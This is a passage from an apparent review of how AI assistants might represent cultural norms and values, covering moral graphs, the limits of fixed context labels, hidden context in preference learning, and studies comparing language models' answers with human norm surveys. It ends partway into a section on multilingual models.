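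They also wanted the graph to be auditable, so that anyone could trace an answer to the value behind it and then to the people who supplied that value. A file of labellers' comparisons does not allow this. Their other requirements are that the target apply to new situations, improve as more people take part, resist manipulation and seem legitimate to those it affects.

The basic unit is a values card, which has a title, a one-line summary and a list of what a person pays attention to when choosing by that value. The lists distinguish between values that share a name, such as honesty. Someone who follows the card "Honest Exchange" looks for precise phrasings and for chances for the other person to share what they know, while someone who follows "Embodied Authenticity" pays attention to whether the words feel true to them, even when speaking is risky. The two would write to the manager differently.

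To collect cards, the researchers had each participant choose one of three difficult questions that a user might ask an assistant: a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asking how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, or a question about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then interviewed the participant. People tend to answer with rules or slogans, so the chatbot asked about similar choices in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. This produced a card for 97% of participants.

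The interviews could also lose information about context. One participant began by calling abortion murder and ended with a card titled "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", since encouraging other faiths would violate their own. The chatbot then ended the interview, and the card does not include this limit.

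A language model, not the participants, generated the contexts from the questions. Each context is a short string that identifies one morally relevant aspect, such as "When advising someone in distress". Another automatic step merged cards that directed attention to the same things.

Participants then compared related value cards. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote a story about someone who used to choose by the first value and now chooses by the second. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The second value counts as wiser if it clarifies what was important about the first, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the first in that context. For the homework question, participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was wiser in this sense, since both aim at a sense of achievement.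 They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, because changing from one to the other means caring about something different. When a majority agree that the second value is wiser, the graph gains an edge, an arrow from the first card to the second labelled with the context.

For the engineer, the context might be "When correcting someone senior in front of others", with these invented cards:

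- **Keeping the peace:** wordings that nobody could take as a challenge.
- **Guarding his standing:** chances for the manager to find and announce the error himself.
- **Shared accuracy:** the people who will rely on the figures, and openings for the manager to explain them.

Suppose that participants judge "Guarding his standing" wiser than "Keeping the peace", and "Shared accuracy" wiser than "Guarding his standing". Each of the two wiser cards has one arrow pointing to it, so counting arrows would produce a tie. Klingefjord and colleagues instead use PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them, in which a link from a highly ranked page counts for more. In its standard form, the score of a card v is

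score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/k(u),

where the sum covers every card u with an arrow to v, k(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, N is the number of cards, and d is usually 0.85. A card with no arrows leaving it shares its score equally among all the cards. The three scores come to 0.18, 0.34 and 0.47, so "Shared accuracy" wins. It benefits from the first judgment as well as the second, because its arrow comes from a card that participants had already judged wiser than another.

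The researchers hoped their method would bring out the values of people with relevant experience. They tested this with "Informed Autonomy", the card that came up most often in interviews with women who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, the card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it concerns one card and one question.

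### From the graph to a reply

To use the graph in a conversation, a system first generates strings that describe the current context. It matches them to the context strings on the graph's edges and retrieves the winning cards for those contexts. It then reasons about which items on the cards apply and writes its reply. The system repeats this at every turn because a user who starts with a practical question may later become distressed and need a different kind of answer.

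Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with GPT-4 in a conversation about the child and his medication, with one of them playing the parent. As with simpler labels, much depends on how the system matches a situation to a context. If it described the engineer's request as "When reporting a technical error", it might never retrieve the three cards above.

The paper proposes two ways to train a model on the graph but does not carry out either. Human raters or a language model could score sample replies by how well they follow the winning card for the context. Or developers could write one reply for each card and train the model to prefer replies based on wiser cards.

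### The American trial

The researchers tested the process on a sample of 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation. OpenAI funded the work, according to *OpenAI x DFT* (Edelman and Klingefjord, 2023). Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and the process produced a graph of 85 values and 100 edges. The graph had only one small cycle, in which judgments about which value was wiser led back to the starting value.

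Afterwards, each participant saw their own card next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. That is high for questions as divisive as abortion, but participants were judging only the part of the graph around their own card, and no model had yet used the graph. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged agreement. Klingefjord and colleagues recognise this risk and say more work is needed to measure it.

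The trial also tested whether the cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw a mix of cards from their own question and the other two, and chose which would be wise to use for their own. They chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3%. The researchers take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations. It could equally mean that the cards are too general to belong to any particular context, which would count against the claim that they are fine-grained.

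Cost confined the trial to the United States, and Klingefjord and colleagues say it remains to be seen how well the process would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. In the engineer's graph, if participants in another country judged "Guarding his standing" wiser than "Shared accuracy" and otherwise agreed, that one reversed arrow would give "Guarding his standing" a score of 0.57 and the other two cards 0.21 each. The same context string would then have a different winning value. If developers pooled the two countries' votes, the larger group of voters would decide the direction of the arrow, unless the contexts also named the community.

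The researchers expect that many conflicts between values will disappear once people describe their values and contexts carefully, or find a third value that balances the two. This resembles the view that most moral disagreements are situational. They accept that some questions may have no balancing value and would show up as cycles. For those questions, they suggest using separate models for different groups or holding a vote.

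In later work by the same group, Klingefjord's *Wise AI* describes a small grant for generating synthetic data and fine-tuning an openly available model on it. The group's organisation, the Meaning Alignment Institute, lists as work in progress a large synthetic moral graph for the same purpose. A synthetic graph would cost far less than interviewing people, but its judgments would come from a language model and could reflect that model's cultural leanings. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the programme from AI systems to institutions. There appears to be no published trial of the moral graph outside the United States.

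## Why might a fixed set of context labels fail?

Rules of thumb, NormBank entries and moral graphs all store a norm or a value together with a description of where it applies. If developers settle those descriptions in advance, the system has a fixed set of context labels. It must then find the label that fits each conversation and apply the norm or value attached to it. Philosophers, legal theorists and machine-learning researchers have given reasons to doubt that this can work for everything people ask.

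### Too many cells

Suppose five features matter for the engineer's message: the manager's rank, how well the two know each other, who else will read it, how serious the error is and how soon someone will use the figures. If each feature has four possible values, there are 1,024 situations. Developers would need a norm for each situation in each community, or 51,200 norms for 50 cultural communities.

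This is a large number, but researchers have filled similar grids. The survey of everyday norms combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations in each of 90 societies, which makes 13,500 cells. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that 13,468 of them contain ratings, with a median of 54 per cell. At that density the engineer's grid would need about 2.8 million ratings. At 50 ratings each, that would take about 55,000 people, roughly twice as many as took part in the survey.

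The main difficulty is how fast the grid grows. A sixth feature would bring it to 204,800 cells, and ten features to more than 52 million. Most of the variation in people's values lies within countries, so fifty communities is also a low count. Dividing countries by religion, region or profession would multiply the cells again. Some cells may also stay empty for reasons other than cost. For example, the survey left out its kissing questions in Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, where the norms may be especially strict.

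A defender of labels can reply that the 51,200 cells do not hold separate facts. If each feature shifts the right degree of bluntness by a fixed amount, regardless of the other features, a community needs one baseline number and three for each of the five features. That makes 16 numbers per community, or 800 for all 50. Letting every pair of features interact raises this to 106 per community, or 5,300 in all. The 90-society survey partly supports this reply, since people in stricter and more permissive societies objected to the same behaviours for much the same reasons and differed mainly in how much weight they gave each objection.

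Using fewer numbers works only if details combine in orderly ways. In NormBank's example of the waiter and the soda, neither his job nor being at work rules out the drink, but the two together do, so the scheme with 16 numbers would get it wrong. The scheme with pairs would get it right, but it would fail if a third detail reversed the answer again, such as a restaurant owner asking the waiter to taste a new drink.

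### Labels that people understand differently

Even a complete set of context labels is useful only if people agree on what the labels mean. "Superior" may cover only a person's line manager in one firm and everyone who joined earlier in another. An error in someone's figures may be a private matter between two colleagues in one office and the whole team's business in another. A developer could correctly record the norm "raise private matters in private" for both offices and still give one of them bad advice by assuming that "private matter" means the same thing in each.

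The label "friend" causes similar trouble. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a story by the philosopher Peter Railton about a traveller called Martha. When an airline strands her overnight in Dallas, she rings an old college friend, Kim, who invites her to stay. In the morning Martha helps herself to breakfast from Kim's refrigerator but does not consider opening the diaries on the shelf. Had she been stranded in Tokyo, where she knows a former exchange student called Kisho, she would have hesitated to ring at all. She could not tell whether he would welcome the call or feel obliged to arrange a proper evening for her when he didn't want to. He might also take offence if he learned that she had been in the city without calling.

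The label "asking an old friend for a favour" applies in both cities. But in Tokyo, Martha doesn't know what the friendship commits each friend to, and neither the label nor the request includes that information.

Developers could replace loaded words with plainer descriptions. Instead of "superior", a label might read "someone who can block the speaker's promotion", and instead of "friend", "someone who would feel bound to offer a bed". Community members could also write their own definitions. This seems workable for many everyday situations. The 90-society survey used 41 translated questionnaires and still found close agreement about which behaviours were vulgar or inconsiderate. But its items were acts such as eating, singing and kissing, which an observer can recognise without knowing how the people are related. Plainer descriptions of relationships often need interpretation too. When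 Brockner and colleagues gave students the same story about a manager who decided alone, the Chinese students were much more likely than the Americans to think he had tried to involve his staff.

### One more detail

A stronger objection is that any finite description can still give the wrong answer, even if everyone understands the labels. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a view of this kind, moral particularism, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In his example, I borrow a book from you and then learn that you stole it from the library. Normally, having borrowed it from you would be a reason to give it back to you. Dancy thinks that I now have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that is outweighed by a stronger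 one.

The manager's seniority is usually a reason for the engineer to correct him privately. If he has told the team that he wants his mistakes corrected in front of everyone, so that juniors learn to speak up, his seniority becomes a reason to copy the team in. But if he is about to present the figures to a client who is on the same mailing list, it may again be better to write to him alone. The label "correcting a superior" stays accurate throughout, but what she should do changes with each new fact.

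The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the same limit in rules that people write. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly covers an ordinary car, but the people who made it may never have thought about a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this the open texture of rules. He traced it partly to ignorance of the facts, since nobody can foresee every combination, and partly to unsettled aims, since the rule-makers have not yet decided whether children's pleasure in a toy matters more than quiet in the park. He thought a more detailed rule would not necessarily be better, because it would settle cases before anyone understood what was at stake in them.

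Hart's argument is milder than Dancy's because he thought most cases fall within a settled core, where people can apply a rule without further thought. A label could therefore work well for most requests and fail in borderline cases. If Dancy is right, even a familiar case may contain a detail that reverses the usual verdict.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge reply to Dancy in *Principled Ethics* (2006). They accept that reasons depend on context but deny that this rules out principles, because a principle can include the dependence. "That an act gives pleasure is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic" is a general principle, although it treats pleasure differently in different cases. For cases where nobody can list all the exceptions, they propose what they call default principles. A default principle for the engineer would be that if the colleague is senior, and nothing else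 about the situation explains why his seniority is not a reason to write privately, then it is a reason to write privately.

This is a good answer to the claim that morality has no principles, and it suggests that a label might work as a default that holds until something overrides it. But a fixed set of labels is still not enough on its own. The answer depends mostly on the clause "nothing else about the situation explains why", and a system can apply that clause only if it recognises that a standing invitation to correct the manager in public is the kind of fact that matters. Developers cannot get that ability from the list of labels, so it has to come from somewhere else, probably from what the model has learned from text.

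### Hidden context

Developers also need evidence about which norm belongs with each label, and they often get it by asking annotators to compare two answers at a time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when the data leave out something that affects the annotators' choices, which the paper calls hidden context. This may be an annotator's income or home country, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions the annotator followed.

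Standard training gives each answer a score, u, and assumes that the scores determine how often annotators choose one answer over another:

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

It then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, when there is hidden context, the resulting scores rank the answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

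BC(a) = (1/N) × Σ p(a, b)

Here p(a, b) is the share of annotators who choose a over b, the sum covers all N answers, and p(a, a) is 1/2. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give any answer any score.

A comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much. In the researchers' example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers. Most of these customers have high incomes and would slightly rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore steers the chatbot away from mentioning the grant, a small gain for most users and a serious loss for the few who need the money to attend.

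The same can happen with the engineer's message. Suppose annotators compare a blunt draft with a soft one, and we could also see how well each draft suits them on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Annotators | Share | Blunt draft | Soft draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Type 2 | 40% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Type 1 annotators like both drafts and slightly prefer the blunt one. Type 2 annotators find the blunt draft unacceptable. The blunt draft wins 60% of the comparisons, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55, against 0.45 for the soft one. Training scores the blunt draft ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher, and the model learns to write bluntly, although the soft draft is much better on average across annotators.

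The obvious remedy is to add a country label. Suppose that 70% of the annotators live in country P and 30% in country Q, and that type 1 makes up 75% of the annotators in P and 25% of those in Q. The overall share of type 1 is still 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 60%. If developers train the model on each country's comparisons separately, it will write bluntly in P and softly in Q.

| Policy | Average in P | Average in Q | Overall |
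|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt draft for everyone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Each country's majority choice | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.82 |
| Soft draft for everyone | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.94 |
| Each person's own favourite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The country label raises the average considerably, from 0.60 to about 0.82, but sending everyone the soft draft would still do better. Country P contains people of both types, and the label doesn't separate out the quarter of its annotators who give the blunt draft zero. If s is the share of type 1 in a country, the blunt draft averages s there and the soft draft averages 0.9s + (1 − s), so the blunt draft is better only when s is above about 91%. Training on comparisons switches to the blunt draft at 50%, so the label leads to the wrong draft in any country where s is between 50% and about 91%.

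More comparisons would not help, because a different population could produce identical data with the averages in the opposite order. If 60% scored the blunt draft 1.0 and the soft one 0, while 40% scored them 0.9 and 1.0, the blunt draft would still win 60% of the time, but it would now have the higher average, 0.96 against 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when context is hidden, no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the averages.

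With more than two drafts, the result also depends on which drafts are in the pool. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses a known defect of the Borda count: it can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose we add a third draft that only hints at the error. Type 1 annotators rank the drafts blunt, soft, hint, and type 2 annotators rank them soft, hint, blunt. Nobody's opinion of the first two drafts has changed, and the blunt draft still beats each of the others 60% to 40%. But the soft draft now has the highest Borda count, 0.63 against 0.57 for the blunt one and 0.30 for the hint, because everyone prefers it to the hint.

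Annotators who understood this could exploit it. If all the type 1 annotators falsely ranked the soft draft below the hint, the soft draft's count would drop to 0.43 and the blunt draft would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about this incentive to misreport, which voting theorists have long recognized in the Borda count.

Hidden context does not always cause harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if it only adds the same kind of random scatter to every answer's score, training usually still ranks the answers by their average scores. The engineer's case goes wrong because the hidden difference between annotators matters a great deal for one draft and hardly at all for the other. Cultural differences may often work this way, since a message that breaks a norm can offend some readers, while a cautious one is only a little dull to the rest.

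One objection to the argument is that country was the wrong label. If developers recorded which type each person was, everyone would get their favourite draft and the average would be 1.0. This is true, but hidden context is by definition information that nobody recorded, and developers have to suspect a difference before they can label it. Another objection is that developers could ask annotators for ratings instead of comparisons, since a model fitted to ratings in the ordinary way learns the average. However, people use rating scales differently and can exaggerate. The averages in the tables also assume that one person's zero is as bad as another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that favouring whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

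Distributional preference learning has the model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. It was tested on a public dataset from Anthropic in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The visible text explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that the scores depended on information missing from the text.

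They then judged each answer by the low end of its range, which penalises answers that some annotators might strongly dislike. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method, used with this cautious rule, reduced that to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

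A cautious rule of this kind would choose the soft draft for the engineer, since its worst score is 0.9. It would need comparisons with other drafts to do so, because a single 60–40 split between two drafts fits many different ranges of scores. The rule would also choose the soft draft in a community where 95% of people were of type 1, even though the blunt draft was better on average. The experiment used two sets of instructions, not two cultures, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would find cultural differences.

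### Norms that change

A table of norms also goes out of date. The 90-society survey of 2023–2024 shares 26 societies and 120 situations with an earlier survey from 2000–2003. Over those two decades, people became more permissive about slightly more than half of these situations. One of the clearer cases is listening to music on headphones, which became more accepted as portable players and then phones became common.

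Survey data on norms can be out of date on the day it is collected. Yao and colleagues note that people's beliefs about what their community expects may lag behind what its members now want, because shared perceptions take time to adjust. A table built on perceived norms could therefore record an expectation that most people have privately given up.

Some norms change too fast and on too small a scale for any survey to capture. Leibo and colleagues distinguish what is appropriate among strangers, which no individual can change alone, from what is appropriate among friends and family, which depends on their shared history. Two friends may come to take turns paying for dinner without ever discussing it. If the engineer's manager once thanked her warmly for a frank correction, the norm between the two has already changed, whatever their country's average is.

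However, a table is easier to update than a trained model. Developers can date each entry, survey a sample of entries every few years and replace only those that have changed. A model learns norms from text written over many decades and may not reliably separate old expectations from new ones. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier, then compared the estimated change with the change between the two surveys.

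| Model | Situations where the model got the direction of change right |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% |
| Guessing "more permissive" every time | 56% |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the fixed guess. Some of the measured change may come from the two surveys sampling different people, and a model might misjudge the past but still know the present well. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that learning from text solves the problem of changing norms, which affects both labels and learned judgement.

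### Evidence from four Asian communities

Yao and colleagues' Re³Culture dataset makes it possible to test some of these arguments. Besides questionnaires, it contains more than 6,000 answers to concrete questions from participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant chose a topic and then a question, but could answer it only after rating it at least 4 on each of three criteria: importance in their culture, distinctiveness and realism. They ranked the values relevant to the question, wrote an answer guided by that ranking and listed responses that would be inappropriate.

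The results are evidence against labels that name only a culture or a person's general outlook. A participant's questionnaire predicted how they ordered their values in a concrete question barely better than guessing (53% against 50%). Other people's questionnaires did worse the more they differed from the participant's own, so a person's profile does help predict their priorities in a particular case, but only slightly. Priorities also reversed between topics. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.20 against 0.15), but self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.36 against 0.12).

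Labels that combine a culture with a topic did better. The value rankings of two answers were most alike when both came from the same culture and topic, and differed more when either changed. This is the best evidence in the dataset for context labels, because it suggests that a priority recorded for one question about family in Japan gives some guidance for the next one.

Differences between demographic groups within a culture, such as age groups or regions, were nearly as large as differences between cultures (0.31 versus 0.35 on the researchers' measure for the Schwartz questionnaire). A culture label therefore leaves out a good deal of variation, as "country P" did in the invented case. People also meant different things by the same topic. The four communities chose questions about arts and traditions about equally often, but differed significantly in which subtopics they considered revealing.

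People who give the same answer may also have different priorities. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared about whether information is accurate and verifiable, and the second about social harm and public order. A table that recorded only the norm would treat their views as the same, although they might well disagree about a true report that caused panic.

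Yao and colleagues also examined why people prefer one answer to another, using feedback on chatbot conversations about values or controversial subjects from an earlier project, PRISM. Only 11% of the feedback mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 56% mentioned helpfulness and 30% mentioned factual accuracy. The reason for a choice is therefore another kind of hidden context. A developer who attached a norm to a community's label because annotators from that community preferred certain answers might be recording a preference for thorough answers instead.

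Several design choices make these results less conclusive. Participants kept only questions they thought would divide cultures, so the differences are probably larger than they would be for ordinary requests. Language models translated the participants' values into Schwartz's categories and sorted the PRISM feedback, and both steps introduce errors. The four communities were all Asian, and three share a Confucian heritage, so the results cannot show how well a topic label would carry over to Nigeria or Brazil.

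### Learning what is appropriate without rules

Developers may not need labels at all. People manage without them most of the time. In another of Railton's stories, Martha and a junior colleague, Rick, chat as they hurry across campus to teach. Rick is up for promotion, but it doesn't occur to either of them to mention it, and neither consults a rule about what to discuss with a superior. To explain how people do this, Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, suggest that people usually act by completing a pattern, using what they remember of similar situations, in the way that a language model predicts the next words of a text.

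They also distinguish explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which members of a community recognise but cannot put into a standard form of words. Their example is how close to stand in conversation. A list of labels can hold only explicit norms. Much of what makes a message to a manager sound right, such as how many apologies are enough, may be implicit.

A language model might learn such things from the enormous amount of writing in which people display them. Leibo and colleagues recall an old puzzle about a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a mobile phone someone has left behind. Researchers once expected that difference to be very hard to specify. A language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to someone, so a developer can tell it to behave as a human janitor would.

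*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that models pick up unwritten norms. The researchers combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked models to predict the average American rating and counted how many participants were further from the average than each model was.

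GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than those of any of the 555 participants. When the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers, the model still outperformed 553 participants, and the models they tested later in 2025 outperformed 98.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 97.8% (GPT-5) and 96.0% (Claude Sonnet 4). The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Strimling and colleagues argue that a person's rating of appropriateness is largely an estimate of a shared standard, but they acknowledge that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

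The models' mistakes show two problems that context labels also have, though these affected few of the 555 scenarios. The first is that a detail can reverse the usual judgment. All four models rated mumbling in a cinema between 1.0 and 1.9, while the human average was 4.0. Mumbling is usually rude, but it is the most considerate way to speak during a film, and the models seem to have applied the usual judgment anyway. The second is that the same phrase can be understood differently. GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7, far below the human average of 6.4. Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants thought of hymns and scripture, while the model interpreted the phrase as someone absorbed in a book.

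A more serious limit is that all the participants were American. Eriksson and colleagues, all of whom also worked on the American study, asked four models the same kind of question about the 90 societies in the international survey. The table gives two correlations and a ratio.

| Model | Agreement with the survey across situations, within a society | Agreement across societies, for one situation | Size of differences between societies, relative to the survey |
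|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

The models predicted well which behaviours people within a society find more acceptable than others. They were much worse at predicting which societies find a given behaviour more acceptable, and they estimated the differences between societies at less than half their real size. Accuracy varied with the behaviour. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.07 for talking and 0.11 for reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour than over ordinary conduct.

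The survey used convenience samples, mostly students, but this is unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' own, the correlation rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. The study can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out. Asking in the local language helped somewhat, and later models may do better.

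The evidence therefore supports learned judgement most strongly for reading a situation and least strongly for telling communities apart. In the engineer's case, a model may be good at recognising that a correction is more awkward in front of a client than between colleagues, but developers would be unwise to rely on it to judge how much more awkward that correction is in Seoul than in Stockholm.

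Leibo and colleagues' proposal still uses contextual information. They oppose a single standard of appropriateness for every user, and they imagine one model behind two apps, one with a blue icon for technical support and one with a red icon for comedy writing. Users accept an app's norms by choosing its icon. They also want communities to shape their own versions of a model by approving or disapproving of what it does. An icon is a coarse context label that the user picks, and a community's own version amounts to a community label. If members of the community disagree, pooling their approval creates the same problem of hidden context as with the annotators in country P.

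### What people can check

The main advantage of a table of labels over a learned sense of appropriateness is that people can inspect it. If the assistant softens the engineer's message and she asks why, developers with a table can show her the label, the norm and which community members supplied it. If the entry is wrong, they can correct it without changing the rest. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the moral graph to be auditable in this way. They consider short lists of principles hard to audit because several vague principles may fit the same answer.

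A table of norms by context label can be harder to audit than it looks. A person or, more often, a language model has to decide which label fits the request, and a reviewer who sees only the norm will miss a mistake at that step. An entry can also be accurate but misleading. For example, "country P: write bluntly" would correctly report the majority's choice but omit that a quarter of P's annotators found the blunt draft unacceptable. To audit the table properly, a reviewer would need the spread of opinion behind each norm.

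Reviewers can also check learned judgement, but only by comparing a model's answers with those of people. Eriksson and colleagues did this when they found that models shrink the differences between societies. Such a test can show that a model misjudges a community but not why, and it covers only the questions it includes. Using one model to check another is also risky. In the American study, the correlations between different models' prediction errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so a second model would tend to miss some of the first one's mistakes.

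Lawmakers face a similar choice. Hart thought every legal system compromises between two needs. People need some rules they can apply to themselves without asking anyone, and officials need to leave other questions open until a real case shows what is at stake. The law uses fixed rules where people most need certainty, and elsewhere it uses standards such as "reasonable care" that courts apply afterwards. An assistant could work the same way, with an explicit default for the engineer's community that its members can read and amend, and a model that judges whether her case is an exception. It could then tell her which default it had set aside and why, but a plausible explanation from the model would not prove that the model had acted on it.

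## Whose values do language models express in surveys?

Researchers compare a model's answers with people's to find its mistakes about what is appropriate, and also to find out which country's people it most resembles when nobody has told it which culture to follow. For the second purpose, they ask the model questions from an international survey and calculate how close its answers are to those of each country's respondents.

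### Turning answers into a score

Most of these studies take their questions from the World Values Survey or Hofstede's Values Survey Module. For each question, researchers compare the share of a country's respondents who chose each option with the model's share for that option. They can get the model's shares by reading the probability it assigns to each option, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by telling the model to write out percentages.

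Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked for percentages and scored them with this formula:

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options. WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how large a share of one set of answers would have to move, and how many options along, to match the other. Dividing by N − 1, the largest possible distance, keeps the score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

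Here is an example with invented answers to the statement that men make better business executives than women.

| | Agree strongly | Agree | Disagree | Disagree strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Country Y | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 5% | 35% | 60% |

When the options have an order, the distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The model's running totals after each of the first three options are 0, 0.05 and 0.40, and country X's are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.70. The gaps are 0.10, 0.25 and 0.30, which add up to 0.65, so the score is 1 − 0.65/3 = 0.78. The same calculation gives 0.52 for country Y, so this model answers more like people in X than people in Y.

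A model that gave every option 25% would express no view, yet it would score 0.87 with both countries, more than the model in the table scores with either. A score of 0.86 therefore means little unless it is compared with the scores for other countries or with a simple baseline.

The way researchers collect a model's answers also affects the result. Many use greedy decoding, which makes the model give its most probable answer every time. If a model assigns 40% to one option and 35% to another, greedy decoding records only the first option and hides how divided the model's answers would otherwise be. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) compared greedy decoding with repeated random sampling and found that greedy decoding misestimated both a model's average closeness to human answers and the spread of its answers.

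### The first findings

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues put 2,556 questions to one Anthropic model. They took 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. Their similarity score also runs from 0 to 1 but ignores the order of the answer options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought this likely reflected its training, which relied mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans.

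The model's answers were also more one-sided than people's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model's answer therefore differed considerably from the Americans' too, though it was closer to theirs than to the Russians'.

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved towards that country's, but sometimes went too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was morally acceptable. The model answered "morally unacceptable" 0.8% of the time when no country was named and 73.9% of the time when asked about a Russian. For a Russian, it answered "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, and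 its explanation cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christianity. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

Atari and colleagues (2023) conducted another early study that became a standard reference. According to Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, the study compared models with people from many countries on psychological tests. The models' results were unusual by worldwide standards and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies.

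Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map uses ten survey questions on subjects such as trust, respect for authority, the importance of God, abortion and national pride. Principal component analysis reduces the answers to two dimensions that keep as much of the variation between countries as possible. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, and the other from traditional to secular values. The models were close together on the map, near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe.

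Tao and colleagues also tried cultural prompting, telling a model to answer as an average person from a named country. For some countries, this brought the model's answers closer to those of people who live there, but for others it failed or made the bias worse, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Randomness, Not Representation*.

### Does speaking a language bring its speakers' values?

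If models leaned Western only because they had a poor command of other languages, the leaning should fade as they improve. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese with three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o.

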